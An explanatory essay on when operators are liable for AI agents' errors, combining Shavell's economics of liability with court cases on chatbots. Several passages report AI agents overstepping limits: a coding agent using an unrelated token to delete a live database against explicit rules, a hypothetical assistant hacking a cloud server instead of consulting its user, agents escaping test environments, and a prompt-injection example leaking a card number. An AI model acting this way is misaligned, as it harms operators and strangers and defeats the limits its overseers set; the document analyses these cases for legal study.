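# What Errors Should an Operator Be Liable for When an AI Agent Acts on Its Behalf?

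## Who can be made to pay when an AI agent gets something wrong?

An AI agent is software built on an AI model that plans and takes actions with little human intervention. Businesses use agents to deal with customers and suppliers, and individuals use them to shop and make bookings. When an agent's mistake loses somebody money, liability law determines whether that person bears the loss or someone else must pay for it. Most of the debate is about the operator, the business or person that deploys the agent and on whose behalf it acts.

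Lawyers and engineers have not agreed on one definition of an AI agent. IMDA's *Legal Responsibility for AI Agents* (2026) lists autonomy, planning and the ability to act as three features that matter for liability. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) convened the working group behind the paper, which had more than 20 members from the country's legal community. A typical agent combines a large language model, which does the planning, with "tools", usually ordinary code that lets the agent search the web, change a database or make a payment. Unlike a system that only writes text, an agent takes actions itself instead of leaving them to a person. It often takes several in a row, and a person may see only the result. The working group thought that this makes it harder to tie an outcome to anyone in particular, and that each added tool increases the damage one mistake can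 do.

### The parties

When a travel agency puts a booking agent on its website, the agency is the operator. The company that trained the agent's AI model is the developer. A second company, which built the agent on that model and supplied it to the agency, is the provider. Travellers who ask the agent questions and hotels where it books rooms are counterparties, because they deal with the agent. A stranger is someone who never dealt with the agent but is harmed by it, such as a person whose private records it exposes on a server.

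Real supply chains are longer than this. A working document that IMDA annexed to its paper lists nine kinds of actor, including companies that supply only the tools and companies that only coordinate the steps of a workflow. One company can also fill several roles. A developer that sells its own shopping agent to the public is also a provider, and an airline that builds its own customer service agent is both provider and operator.

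A consumer can be an operator too. *Inherent and emergent liability issues in LLM-based agentic systems* (Gabison and Xian, 2025) includes a traveller with a trip-planning agent and a shopper with a bargain-hunting agent among its examples of a principal, the term in law and economics for someone who delegates a task. IMDA's nearest term, "deployer", covers only enterprises, and the European Union's AI Act likewise leaves out people who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes. But a traveller who uses her own agent is in much the same position as a travel agency that uses one, because the agent acts for her and a hotel it deals with may want to be paid.

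### Three jobs

Agents advise, transact and negotiate. The travel agency's agent advises when it tells a traveller whether a ticket is refundable. It transacts when it books the ticket and charges a card. It negotiates when it bargains with a hotel over the price of forty rooms for a conference.

An AI agent's mistakes cause harm differently depending on whether it is advising, transacting or negotiating. Bad advice does harm only once somebody acts on it, so the listener has a chance to doubt or check it first. A bad transaction can be complete before anyone has looked at it. Mistakes in negotiation are also harder to identify, because a disappointing price may not be a mistake. Whether a ticket is refundable can be checked, but there is no correct price for forty rooms against which to judge the agent's work.

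### Six kinds of error

The errors that cost people money fall into six kinds. The table gives an example of each for the travel agency's agent and shows who loses money before any court rules.

| Kind of error | Example | Who is out of pocket at first |
|---|---|---|
| False statement | The agent tells a traveller that a ticket is refundable when it is not. | The traveller |
| Act beyond instructions | Told only to hold two rooms, the agent pays for them in full. | The travel agency |
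| Bad bargain within instructions | Allowed to pay up to $200 a night, the agent pays $195 for rooms on general sale at $120. | The travel agency |
| Technical malfunction | A price feed fails and the agent sells a $900 holiday for $9. | The travel agency |
| Error induced by an outsider's manipulation | Text hidden in a web page causes the agent to send a traveller's card number to a thief. | The traveller |
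| Harm to a stranger | The agent breaks into a server and exposes the records of people who have never heard of the travel agency. | Those people |

In half of these cases the operator already bears the loss and wants to escape it, usually by cancelling the deal. If the travel agency may cancel the $9 holiday, the traveller loses the bargain; otherwise the agency is $891 worse off. So a rule on operator liability has to cover both when the operator must pay compensation and when it must stand by a deal its agent made.

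Errors like some of these have already happened. In April 2026, a coding agent was working for PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. According to *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), the agent ran into a problem with its login credentials, found an access token in an unrelated file, and used it to delete the storage volume that held the company's live database. The backups were also lost, and the whole episode took about nine seconds. The agent broke explicit safety rules that PocketOS had given it, but PocketOS had also left a token that could delete live data within its reach. An operator limits an agent through both instructions and access, and here the agent had more access than its instructions allowed it to use.

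The best-known malfunction involved older software that followed fixed rules. Quoine, the operator of a cryptocurrency exchange in Singapore, failed to update security credentials and so stopped receiving market prices. A trading program belonging to another firm, B2C2, then sold Ethereum for Bitcoin at about 250 times the market rate. Singapore's highest court ruled that Quoine was bound by the trades.

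One incident can fall under several headings at once. IMDA's working group based much of its discussion on an invented case of this kind. Alice has told her personal assistant agent to ask her before it buys anything or opens sensitive data that she has not already cleared. She tells it to sign her up for a popular class when booking opens at midnight. Her card details are in a document hosted by a cloud company whose service is down for maintenance, so the agent hacks into the company's servers to get it. The break-in disrupts the company's business and makes other customers' files public, and some of those customers lose money to identity thieves. The agent wrote in its reasoning that it should consult Alice on this kind of step, but also that she was asleep and the class might fill up.

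This is an act beyond instructions for Alice and harm to a stranger for the people whose files leaked. The cloud company is harder to classify because the agent had been using its service all along, though the working group treated it as a third party.

### Why the agent cannot pay

A legal person is anyone or anything that can own property, make contracts, and sue or be sued in its own name. Humans and companies qualify. AI agents do not, and IMDA adds that nobody can meaningfully hold them accountable for harm. A judgment against the booking agent would be worthless because it has no money or other assets that a court could seize.

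In agency law, an agent is a legal person whom another person, the principal, authorises to deal with outsiders. Gabison and Xian point out that this relationship requires both sides to consent, which current AI agents cannot do. An AI agent is therefore not an agent in the legal sense, though a court may still borrow rules from agency law to decide whether its operator is bound. A human clerk who cheats or injures a customer is personally liable, and the employer may be liable as well. If software does the clerk's job, the employer is the only one of those two left to sue.

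That leaves the operator and the companies behind it. How they should divide the compensation among themselves is a separate question. If none of them is liable, the victim bears the loss, which can happen even when everyone has behaved well. IMDA's working group accepted that the break-in in Alice's case might have occurred even if each party had taken reasonable care. Most of its members nevertheless thought courts could deal with many cases under existing contract and negligence law, and worried more about the cost and difficulty of proving what went wrong.

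Gabriel Weil, a law professor at the University of Houston, is less optimistic. He warns in Stanciuc (2026), *Trump's AI liability push leaves rogue-agent blame unclear*, that agents could do what would be a crime for a human, "and yet no one could be liable under current law." Part of the problem is that the main American hacking statute requires proof of intent, which is hard to find when no person meant the agent to break in. However, a victim who cannot show intent may still be able to show carelessness under another kind of law.

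### Pleading that the AI acted by itself

If an AI agent is not a person, its operator should not escape liability by blaming it. Some operators have tried, including Air Canada, which described its website chatbot as a "separate legal entity". According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 316 (Krell)* (2025), an analysis for legislators, no defendant had yet succeeded with this kind of defense. California decided to rule it out in advance.

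The California Legislature's *Assembly Bill No. 316* (2025) adds one section to the state's Civil Code. Under it, a defendant who "developed, modified, or used" AI may not plead that "the artificial intelligence autonomously caused the harm to the plaintiff." This covers developers, providers and operators, with no exception for small firms or private individuals. The governor approved the bill on October 13, 2025, and the law firm Baker Botts gives January 1, 2026 as its effective date.

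Despite the ban, the final text lets defendants raise any other affirmative defense, with evidence on causation and foreseeability, and offer evidence of other people's comparative fault. Plaintiffs must still prove every element of their case. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that courts might read the bill as excluding all evidence about an AI system, even evidence on these issues. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *AB 316* (2025) records an amendment of September 2, 2025 to clarify the point.

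So AB 316 does not make operators liable for whatever their agents do. The travel agency may not say "the agent did it, not us," but it may still argue that it tested the agent carefully and that no sensible business would have foreseen what happened. When an agent behaves unexpectedly, the barred defense and the permitted one can rest on much the same facts, and judges will have to decide where one ends and the other begins. Fiscal analysts in the state senate thought that removing the defense might encourage more people to sue and help more of them win. That is possible, but the defense had never succeeded, so it probably wasn't deterring many plaintiffs.

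The clearest federal statement has come from Andrew Ferguson, chair of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main American consumer protection agency. He spoke at a Reuters event on September 25, 2026, after several AI companies' agents had broken out of test environments. Zweifel-Keegan's *A view from DC* reports that he argued that when someone tells a tool to do something and the tool does it, nobody asks "what do we do about the tool?" Ferguson objected to describing agents in human terms because he thinks it lets companies escape responsibility for results they caused. He also thought it was too early for new legislation and wanted to see first what existing consumer protection and product liability law could do.

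According to Brinsa, Ferguson also claimed that where companies had said a system slipped out of human control, the audit trails (logs of instructions and actions) later showed that it had followed its instructions. PocketOS does not fit that description, because its agent broke written rules. The comparison with a tool is most persuasive when an agent carries out bad instructions. It is weaker for an agent that departs from its instructions, unless one adds that whoever grants access is responsible for how the agent uses it. Brinsa makes roughly that argument, which goes further than Ferguson's.

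The remarks are not law, and no rule or court decision backs them. Ferguson's record also suggests he would apply them only within limits. In 2024, as a commissioner, he dissented when the FTC acted against Rytr, a company whose AI writing tool could produce fake customer reviews. He argued that a company is not liable merely because others could misuse its product. The FTC withdrew its order against Rytr in December 2025.

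### Three routes and three standards

Someone can bring a claim against the operator under contract law, tort law or statute. Contract law enforces agreements, so a hotel can use it to demand payment for rooms that the agent booked, and a traveller can use it to insist on the quoted fare. It also lets the parties divide risks beforehand. In an example from IMDA, a company whose staff review its agent's purchases once a week might negotiate a right to cancel any purchase within a week. In general, though, only the parties to a contract can enforce it.

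Tort law covers civil wrongs other than breach of contract, and people can use it even if they have no contract with the defendant. The usual claim is negligence. The claimant must show that the defendant owed a duty of care and breached it, and that the breach caused a reasonably foreseeable kind of loss. Gabison and Xian distinguish two ways a principal can be liable in tort. It may be at fault itself for choosing or supervising its agent carelessly, or it may be vicariously liable for a wrong someone else committed, as an employer is for an employee's.

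The third route is statute. Many existing statutes, including those on consumer protection and data protection, apply to a business whether it acts through staff or software. Legislators are also drafting new ones for AI agents. Graham (2026) reports in *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* that US Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill that would make both operators and developers liable for hacking by AI agents. According to Stanciuc, a draft bill from Representative Lori Trahan would hold developers responsible for harm even if they took reasonable care.

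On any of these routes, the law needs a standard for which errors the operator is liable for. Under strict liability, the operator pays for harm the agent's error causes, however careful the operator was. Under reasonable reliance, the operator pays, or is bound by the deal, only if a sensible counterparty would have believed what the agent said or offered. Under negligence in supervision, the operator pays only if it chose, tested, limited or watched the agent with less than reasonable care.

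## How does a liability rule change what an operator spends on preventing errors?

The choice between these three standards also affects how many mistakes agents make, because an operator that expects to pay for errors has a reason to prevent them. Economists have studied this effect since the 1970s, mostly in accidents such as car crashes, and much of their reasoning also applies to AI agents.

### What precaution is worth

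Preventing errors costs money, and beyond some point it costs more than it saves. Steven Shavell, in *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (1980), looked for the rule that leaves society with the most after it subtracts both accident losses and the cost of avoiding them from the benefits of an activity. Shavell, an economist at Harvard Law School, extended the model in a 1987 book and set out a simple version of it in *Liability for Accidents* (2005). Suppose an operator spends x on care, the probability of an accident is then p(x), and an accident does harm h. The best level of care is the one that minimizes

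x + p(x)h

The second part is the expected harm, which is the probability of an accident times the harm it does. Expected harm falls as the operator spends more on care, but each extra dollar reduces it by less than the one before. The total is therefore lowest when one more dollar of care would reduce expected harm by exactly a dollar.

Suppose the travel agency's agent holds 100,000 conversations a year and each error costs a customer $200. The agency can run the agent without checks, add an automated check that compares the agent's answers with the fare rules, or add both the automated check and human review.

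| Precaution | Cost of checking | Errors per year | Harm to customers | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No checks | $0 | 2,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Automated check | $100,000 | 1,000 | $200,000 | $300,000 |
| Automated check and human review | $350,000 | 600 | $120,000 | $470,000 |

The automated check is the best choice, even though it leaves 1,000 errors. It prevents errors at $100 each, and each error costs customers $200. Human review prevents another 400 errors, but at $625 each. It would be worth paying for if an error cost customers $1,000.

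An agency that never has to pay for errors considers only the cost of checking, so it chooses no checks. It saves $100,000, and its customers lose an extra $200,000. If it has to pay for every error, its costs match the last column and it buys the automated check. It would also buy that check under a negligence rule that required it.

Shavell's 1980 model leaves out the cost of running the courts, people's dislike of risk and any concern for who ends up with the money. Under these assumptions, $300,000 is the best total whether the agency or its customers bear the remaining $200,000 of harm. The model only shows how to keep the total down, so anyone who thinks victims deserve compensation for its own sake needs a further argument.

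The example also assumes that the agency knows how many errors each precaution leaves, which may not be true. *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (Catalini, Hui and Wu, 2026) warns that using AI to check AI can create false confidence, because the two systems may share blind spots. If the automated check overlooks the same fare rules as the agent, more than 1,000 errors could remain without anyone at the agency noticing. The paper argues more broadly that agents' work keeps getting cheaper, while checking it still takes scarce human time. As this gap grows, firms find it profitable to use agents whose work nobody has verified, because the firms keep the gains and other people bear part of the risk.

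### How carefully and how much

So far the number of conversations has been fixed, but in practice the agency chooses it, and even a well-checked agent makes more mistakes if the agency uses it more. Economists distinguish the level of care, which is how much precaution someone takes with each use, from the activity level, which is how much use there is. In Shavell's example, a careful driver still puts pedestrians at some risk with every mile. If she pays nothing for accidents that happen despite her care, she has no reason to skip a trip she barely wants to make.

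With the automated check in place, each of the agency's conversations costs $1 in checking and $2 in expected harm. Leaving aside other running costs, a conversation is worth having only if it brings in more than $3 of benefit. Suppose the agency could have the agent message past customers about seat upgrades, and each of these conversations would bring in $1.50 of benefit. If the agency pays only for the check, it gains 50 cents per conversation. Counting the $2 of expected harm to customers, each conversation is a net loss of $1.50.

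A negligence rule does not correct this. Courts applying it ask whether the defendant took enough care, and rarely whether it should have done less of the activity. Shavell suggests this may be because judges would struggle to work out the right amount of activity. Under strict liability the agency pays the $2 as well, so it drops the upgrade messages. Strict liability can also reduce customers' demand by raising prices. Taxi drivers who must compensate injured pedestrians charge higher fares, so passengers take fewer rides.

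The activity level may matter more for AI agents than for human staff. To hold twice as many conversations, an agency has to hire more clerks, whereas with an AI agent it mostly has to pay for more computing.

### When the customer can prevent the error too

Shavell calls an accident unilateral if only the injurer can realistically prevent it. His examples include a plane that crashes into a house and a surgeon who performs the wrong operation on an anaesthetized patient. Strangers whose private records an agent exposes can do similarly little to prevent it. If an agent wrongly tells a traveller that her ticket is refundable, she may be able to catch the error by reading the fare conditions before she pays, so her case is bilateral, like an accident between a driver and a pedestrian.

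In a bilateral case, the cost of the victim's care also counts. If reading the fare conditions takes 50 cents' worth of each customer's time and catches every error, it costs $50,000 a year across 100,000 conversations, which is cheaper than anything the agency could do. If the conditions are long and reading them takes $5 worth of time, the cost is $500,000, more than the total cost of the errors. Customers also use an agent partly to avoid such reading. A sensible customer would therefore rely on some answers and check others, and applying the reasonable reliance standard means deciding which answers belong in each group.

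If an operator always pays in full, customers have no financial reason to check for errors. The usual remedy is a defense of contributory negligence, under which a customer who took less than reasonable care cannot recover damages. In Shavell's model, strict liability with this defense leads both sides to take the right amount of care, provided the court sets the customer's standard correctly. But the defense removes one advantage of strict liability, that a court needs to know only how much harm occurred. To set a standard for customers, the court must also work out what checking costs them and how many errors it would catch.

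Shavell proved that no liability rule that depends only on the parties' care and the harm can lead both injurers and victims to choose the right level of activity. The agency will use its agent the right amount only if it bears the whole loss from each error, and the same is true of customers deciding how much to rely on the agent. A rule cannot make both of them bear the whole loss, so the better rule depends on whose activity it is more important to limit.

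### Victims who never claim

Even an operator that is liable for every error pays only when someone makes a claim. Many people would not go to court over $200. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system costs a dollar or more to run for every dollar that victims receive.

Suppose one in four victims files a claim. Without checks, the agency faces 500 claims and pays $100,000. With the automated check, it pays $50,000 in claims and $100,000 for the check, a total of $150,000. The agency therefore skips the check, and customers suffer all 2,000 errors even though the law makes it liable for each one. With these figures, the check saves the agency money only if more than half the victims claim.

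The waste can be much larger. In an example from Shavell's survey, a $1 precaution would reduce the probability of a $100 loss from 100% to 1%. A lawsuit would cost the victim $200, and she considers only the $100 she could recover, so victims don't sue and injurers don't take the precaution. If injurers expected lawsuits, the expected total cost would fall from $100 to $4, including the cost of the occasional lawsuit.

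If only a fraction q of victims claim, courts can make up for the missing claims by multiplying damages by 1/q. If one victim in four claims, the agency would pay $800 for each error that reaches a court. It would face $400,000 in damages without checks, or $300,000 in total with the automated check, so it would again buy the check. Polinsky and Shavell, in *Punitive Damages* (1998), argue that courts should ordinarily award more than the loss to deter harm if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. An operator that hid its agent's mistakes would meet that test, but one whose mistakes were obvious to every victim probably would not.

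The multiplier depends on an accurate estimate of q, and raising damages may change how many people claim. If the prospect of $800 led every victim to claim, each error would cost the agency $800, which is more than the $625 cost of preventing one through human review. The agency would then add human review, raising the total cost to society from $300,000 to $470,000. It is also difficult to count the victims who don't claim, though this may be easier for AI agents than for many older risks, because an operator that keeps its agent's conversations can sample them for unreported errors.

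### Operators that cannot pay

A court can order an operator to pay more than it owns. *The Judgment Proof Problem* (Shavell, 1986) gives the example of an injurer with assets of $30,000, for whom liability of $100,000 is no worse than liability of $30,000. The injurer then has too little reason to be careful and too much reason to engage in the risky activity.

Suppose every victim of the travel agency's errors files a claim, but the agency has only $250,000 in assets to pay for checks and damages. Without checks, claims of $400,000 bankrupt it. With the automated check, it spends $100,000 and then owes $200,000, so it still goes bankrupt. The agency's owners gain from the check only if its assets exceed $300,000. That threshold falls to $100,000 under a negligence rule that requires only the automated check, because an agency that buys the check owes nothing for the remaining errors. This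 is why Shavell finds that limited assets weaken incentives less under negligence than under strict liability.

A firm that easily handles everyday complaints may still have too little incentive to prevent rare disasters. In an example from Shavell's survey, a firm with $100,000 in assets creates a 1% risk of pollution that would do $1 million of harm. If the harm came from an agent leaking data instead, and a $5,000 safeguard would remove the risk, the safeguard would be worth buying because the expected harm is $10,000. But the operator can lose only its $100,000 in assets, so its own expected loss is $1,000 and it would not buy the safeguard. A private individual such as Alice, whose assistant broke into a cloud company's servers to book a class, may have even less to lose relative to the harm her agent could do.

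*Spreading the Risk of Scalable Legal Services* (2026) identifies the same problem among companies that sell AI legal services. Many are young firms with limited funds, and they probably do not fully consider the losses they might cause users. Many also limit their liability in their terms of service, which further weakens their incentive to prevent errors.

Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan argue in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures* that victims who don't sue and defendants who can't pay are separate problems, though some economists have treated them as one. If only one in four victims sues, fourfold damages can restore a solvent operator's incentive to prevent errors, but they add no incentive for an operator that already can't pay the original judgment.

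For operators with few assets, the law has to act before the harm occurs. It could require them to hold minimum assets or insurance, or tax them an amount equal to the expected harm. In the data leak example that tax would be $10,000, which the operator could afford. A minimum asset requirement would exclude some small firms whose services are worth more than the harm they do. Regulators could also order operators to install particular safeguards, though they may know less than the firms about what works. Shavell (1984), in *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, includes inability to pay and the chance of escaping a lawsuit among the four main considerations in choosing between liability and direct regulation.

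### Customers can leave, outsiders cannot

Operators may have reasons to prevent errors even if no court would make them pay. Customers can leave after a bad experience, or pay more to a company they trust. Whether these incentives can replace liability depends on who is harmed and what they know.

In *Liability for AI Agents* (2025), Maarten Herbosch, a law professor at KU Leuven, separates people who chose to rely on an AI agent from outsiders who did not. The first group includes a client who uses an AI tool in place of a lawyer and a doctor who uses an agent to analyze scans. The outsiders include a patient who does not know that the doctor used AI and a cyclist hit by a semi-autonomous car. People in the first group can compare products, check the output or stop using the agent. Herbosch argues that if they were fully informed, they would choose the better agents and developers would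 have to compete on quality. The law would then need to do little more than make developers disclose what they know.

He doubts that information is ever that good, because developers cannot fully predict what their own systems will do. For highly complex systems, he therefore favors holding developers strictly liable to users, with liability reduced if the user was careless.

Herbosch's first group consists mainly of operators. The travel agency's customers fall between his two groups, because they chose the agency but not its agent, and some may not realize they are talking to software. Shavell's analysis of restaurants and food poisoning fits them better. He assumed that diners consider the full price of a meal, which is the menu price plus the loss they expect from getting ill. If they know how risky each restaurant is, a restaurant with a dirty kitchen will lose customers even without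 liability.

Without checks, a customer's expected loss from the agent's errors is $4 per conversation. The automated check reduces it to $2 and costs $1. A customer who knew this would pay the agency $1 more to save $2, so the agency would install the check without any threat of a lawsuit. But if customers knew only how often travel agencies' AI agents go wrong on average, an agency that installed the check could not prove that its agent was better. It could not charge the extra dollar, so no agency would install the check. If customers also underestimated the average risk, they would use such agents too much.

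Customers of AI agents are probably closer to the second case than the first. Few can measure an operator's error rate, and some errors never come to light. For example, a traveller whose agent wrongly tells her that there is no cheaper flight may never find out, so she won't claim compensation or warn anyone else. Prices and reputation protect customers best against errors that they notice and can trace to a particular operator.

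Outsiders have much less protection. The cyclist did not buy the car, so he cannot demand a discount for the danger or switch to a safer brand. People whose records leak from a server that the agent hacked are not the travel agency's customers, so they cannot take their business elsewhere. News of the break-in might scare off travellers who fear for their own data, but the agency's lost sales need bear no relation to what the strangers lost. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (Trout, 2025) likewise finds that market forces support liability when accidents harm a product's users, but provide too little discipline when catastrophic accidents harm others. Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has an interest in the second finding, but it follows from the same reasoning as Shavell's.

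Herbosch concludes that outsiders should have claims against both the developer and the business that uses the agent. At one point he calls strict liability necessary to give both the right incentives towards outsiders, but in his full framework he rejects it for operators as too inflexible. He argues instead that the law should demand more care from an operator the more it knows about its agent. He also worries that operators might not deploy some useful agents if they had to pay for all of the harm but could charge for only part of the benefit. For example, medical software that improves through use also helps later patients, and the operator cannot charge for that. Even so, he accepts that in simple cases, where the operator has all the relevant information, the ideal rule may come close to strict liability.

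## When should an operator answer for a false statement that a customer believed?

Under the reasonable reliance standard, an operator does not have to compensate a customer who should have doubted or checked the agent's answer. In Canada and other common law countries, reasonable reliance has long been an element of negligent misrepresentation, a tort that covers careless false statements by sellers and advisers. The best-known decision applying it to a chatbot is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small claims case decided by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal.

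### The bereavement fare

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on November 11, 2022. The same day, Moffatt went to Air Canada's website to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto and asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are reduced fares for travel after a death in the family. The chatbot replied that someone who had already travelled could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The words "bereavement fares" in the reply linked to another page, which ruled out requests after the trip. Moffatt booked flights both ways at full price and applied for the reduction on November 17. Air Canada refused, although an employee later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

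To win, Moffatt had to prove that Air Canada owed a duty of care, that its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading, that it made the statement negligently, that Moffatt reasonably relied on it, and that the reliance caused a loss.

The duty was easy to establish. Christopher Rivers, who decided the case, found that it followed from the commercial relationship between a service provider and a consumer. A travel agency would owe its customers the same duty when its AI agent describes a fare.

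The statement was clearly misleading, so Air Canada instead denied responsibility for it. The airline argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The phrase "separate legal entity" was Rivers's description of what this argument implied. He called it a remarkable submission and held that the chatbot was part of the airline's website and that the airline was responsible for everything on the site.

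Rivers's reasoning on negligence is thin. He found in one sentence that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to ensure that its chatbot was accurate. He did not say what a careful airline would have done, and Air Canada had not told him what kind of chatbot it used or how it had tested it. Perhaps two contradictory statements on one website were enough evidence of carelessness when the airline offered no evidence of care. But if any false answer proves negligence, the negligence requirement no longer protects careful operators. Steve Hedley of University College Cork, in the email thread headed Daly (2024), *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called the ruling a low-level decision that analyzed the problem rather superficially. The Canadian lawyer Barry Sookman, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), described it as an incremental development from earlier law on pre-programmed tools.

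Air Canada's better argument was that it was unreasonable to rely on the chatbot when the correct rule was one click away. Rivers replied that the airline had not explained why its bereavement page was more trustworthy than its chatbot, or why customers should check one part of its website against another. Moffatt had no way of knowing which part was right. Moffatt had also phoned the airline that day and learned that the reduced fare would be about $380 each way, but there was no evidence that the employee mentioned the rule on late applications.

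Rivers accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at the full fare. He compared what Moffatt had paid with what the flights would have cost at the bereavement rate and awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The amounts listed in the decision give a loss of $670.88, because two of its sums are wrong by $10 each.) Damages in this tort are meant to put claimants where they would have been without the false statement, but the award effectively gave Moffatt the trip at the price the chatbot had led a customer to expect, which is roughly what a contract claim would have achieved.

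### A chatbot that promised 100,000 yuan

A Chinese user who sued over a chatbot's false statements was less successful. According to Song and Wu (2026), in *全国首例生成式AI“幻觉”引发侵权之诉* ("China's first lawsuit over a generative AI 'hallucination'"), the user, Liang, asked a general-purpose chatbot in June 2025 about applying to a university. It gave him false information about a campus. When he objected, it said it was right and offered him 100,000 yuan, about $14,000, if it was wrong. Liang then showed it the university's own admissions information. The chatbot said it had made a mistake and suggested that he sue in the Hangzhou Internet Court. He did, and asked for 9,999 yuan.

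The company that ran the chatbot had also trained its model, so it was both developer and operator. The court held that the chatbot's offer was not the company's promise. One of its reasons was that neither general social understanding nor business practice gave Liang grounds for reasonable reliance on a randomly generated offer. (Contract law has further rules on when an agent's promise binds its operator.)

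The court required proof of fault for the false information itself. It held that a company offering such a service must strictly screen out illegal content, warn users prominently that answers may be wrong, and use the industry's usual techniques to improve accuracy. This company had put warnings on its welcome page, in its user agreement and on the chat screen. It also used retrieval-augmented generation, in which the software looks up documents before the model answers, so the court found no fault. Liang had not proved any loss either, and the court thought the false information had not materially affected his decisions about where to apply.

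The law firm King & Wood Mallesons, in CTILS's *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”* (2026), dates the court's announcement to December 29, 2025. The firm adds that neither side appealed and that the court had not published the judgment when the article was written.

Liang's case was weak under any version of the reliance standard, because he spotted the error himself and was arguing with the chatbot before it offered him money. The two cases also differ in how much the operator knew about the subject. Air Canada sets its own refund rules, so a customer can hardly find a better authority on them, whereas the Chinese company had no special knowledge of the university, whose website was the obvious place to look. A travel agency's AI agent might likewise deserve more trust on the agency's cancellation fee than on a foreign country's visa rules.

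### Two German courts on whether people check

German courts have been less willing to assume that people doubt what a machine tells them. In April 2025 someone asked a chatbot on the website of Aesthetify, a cosmetic clinic, whether the clinic's managing directors were specialists in plastic and aesthetic surgery. The chatbot falsely answered that they were, and in reply to two more questions it gave them specialist titles that do not exist. Verbraucherzentrale NRW, a consumer association, sued the clinic and won in the Higher Regional Court of Hamm on May 12, 2026.

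The clinic argued that consumers know AI makes mistakes and would also look at the doctors' profiles on its website, which were correct. The court knew of no general experience to support this. It thought many consumers place particular trust in a computer's answer because they believe machines make fewer mistakes than people. It cited no study for this, and the claim may become less true as people get used to AI. The court also relied on the clinic's own conduct, reasoning that the clinic would hardly have chosen to communicate with its customers through a chatbot if they distrusted such answers.

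The clinic also said that its chatbot worked autonomously and had learned only from the clinic's own texts, none of which contained the false claim. But after the complaint, the clinic quickly stopped the false answers by telling the chatbot to respond neutrally to questions about specialists and adding a filter for the German word. The court took this as proof that the clinic controlled what its chatbot said, and held that it could reasonably have taken the same steps before launch. DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) treats the Hamm and Air Canada decisions as early signs that judges will apply the same liability standards to chatbots as to static web pages. The Hamm decision was not final as of June, and the clinic had permission to appeal to Germany's Federal Court of Justice, according to CMS's *Verbraucherzentrale Nordrhein-Westfalen e.V.v. Aesthetify GmbH* (2026).

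Sixteen days after Hamm, a regional court in Munich ruled against Google. According to the judgment (LG München I, 2026), when users searched for a publisher's trading name together with the German word for "scam", Google's AI Overview, a generated summary above the search results, described the business as known for dubious practices. It also linked the publisher to unrelated companies, a connection that none of the cited web pages made. In Germany, a search engine that only lists other people's pages is normally liable only after someone notifies it of an obvious violation. *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that the court denied Google this protection because the overview was a new statement of Google's own and people could search the web without it.

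Google argued that users could follow the links and knew not to trust AI blindly. The court accepted that this might be true, but held that a speaker usually remains liable for a false statement even if further research would disprove it. German courts already apply this rule to newspaper headlines, which many people read without turning to the article. The overview was complete in itself and gave no hint that it might be unreliable. The court added that the feature would lose much of its value if people had to open every link. The links may not help much anyway. *German court holds Google liable for false AI Overview answers* (Bonk, 2026) mentions a study which found that the overviews regularly contain facts their cited sources do not support.

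In the Munich case, the publishers' reputation suffered because other people read the false statements. The publishers had not relied on the statements themselves. A reader's failure to check the overview is a poor defense against publishers who cannot make her check it, but it might be a better one if the reader herself sued after losing money by believing the overview. Both German courts also issued injunctions (orders to stop), and the Munich court noted that this kind of claim does not depend on fault. Neither court had to decide when a customer can recover money. Vetrugno lists earlier decisions from Frankfurt and Hamburg and sees German courts converging, though so far they agree mainly that a company must answer for its AI's statements as its own. *Google pushes back against major Munich court ruling* (So, 2026) reported in June that Google was set to appeal.

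### When is it sensible to believe an agent?

We can make the standard more precise by treating checking as a precaution like any other. If an answer is wrong with probability p and a wrong answer would cost the customer L, she should check it when checking costs less than pL. For the travel agency's unchecked agent, pL is $4 (a 2% chance of losing $200), so she should read the fare conditions if that takes 50 cents' worth of her time, but not if it takes $5 worth. If the agency adds the automated check, which halves the errors, pL falls to $2, and she can reasonably rely on more of the agent's answers without checking them.

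Higher stakes give the customer more reason to check. If the traveller is about to spend $2,000 on a nonrefundable holiday, a 1% risk of error costs her $20 on average, so she should spend the $5 to check. Yet courts often treat high stakes as a reason to demand more from the operator. The Hamm judges stressed how much patients care about a surgeon's qualifications and held health care businesses to especially strict standards. Both views can hold because higher stakes justify more care on both sides. Liability should then depend on who can find the error more cheaply. Aesthetify, for example, already knew whether its own directors were specialists.

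Hindsight makes it easy to overestimate the value of a cheap check. Once a customer knows that an answer was false, opening the link beside it looks like an obvious precaution, but beforehand it was one of many links beside answers that were mostly right. At an error rate of 2%, customers have to read the conditions 50 times on average to find one mistake. If each check costs 50 cents, finding a $200 error costs $25, which is still worthwhile, but at $5 per check it costs $250. Checking also may not show the customer which statement is right. If Moffatt had opened the link, he would have had two contradictory statements from the same airline.

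Expertise makes checking easier and can make an error obvious. A corporate travel manager who has booked hundreds of bereavement fares might have known at once that Air Canada's chatbot was wrong. The Hamm court used as its standard an averagely informed, attentive and sensible consumer considering cosmetic treatment, who knows roughly what a medical specialist is but not how a doctor becomes one. The way a customer asks may matter too, since the court left open whether an operator is liable if a user provokes a false answer with leading questions.

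Customers' knowledge of AI is harder to deal with. A presiding judge at the Hangzhou court, commenting on the case there in Song and Wu's report, urged the public to verify what chatbots tell them and never to follow it blindly. The Hamm judges described how they thought people behave, while the Hangzhou judge said how people should behave. "Reasonable" can mean either, and an operator will prefer the second meaning because most customers fall short of it.

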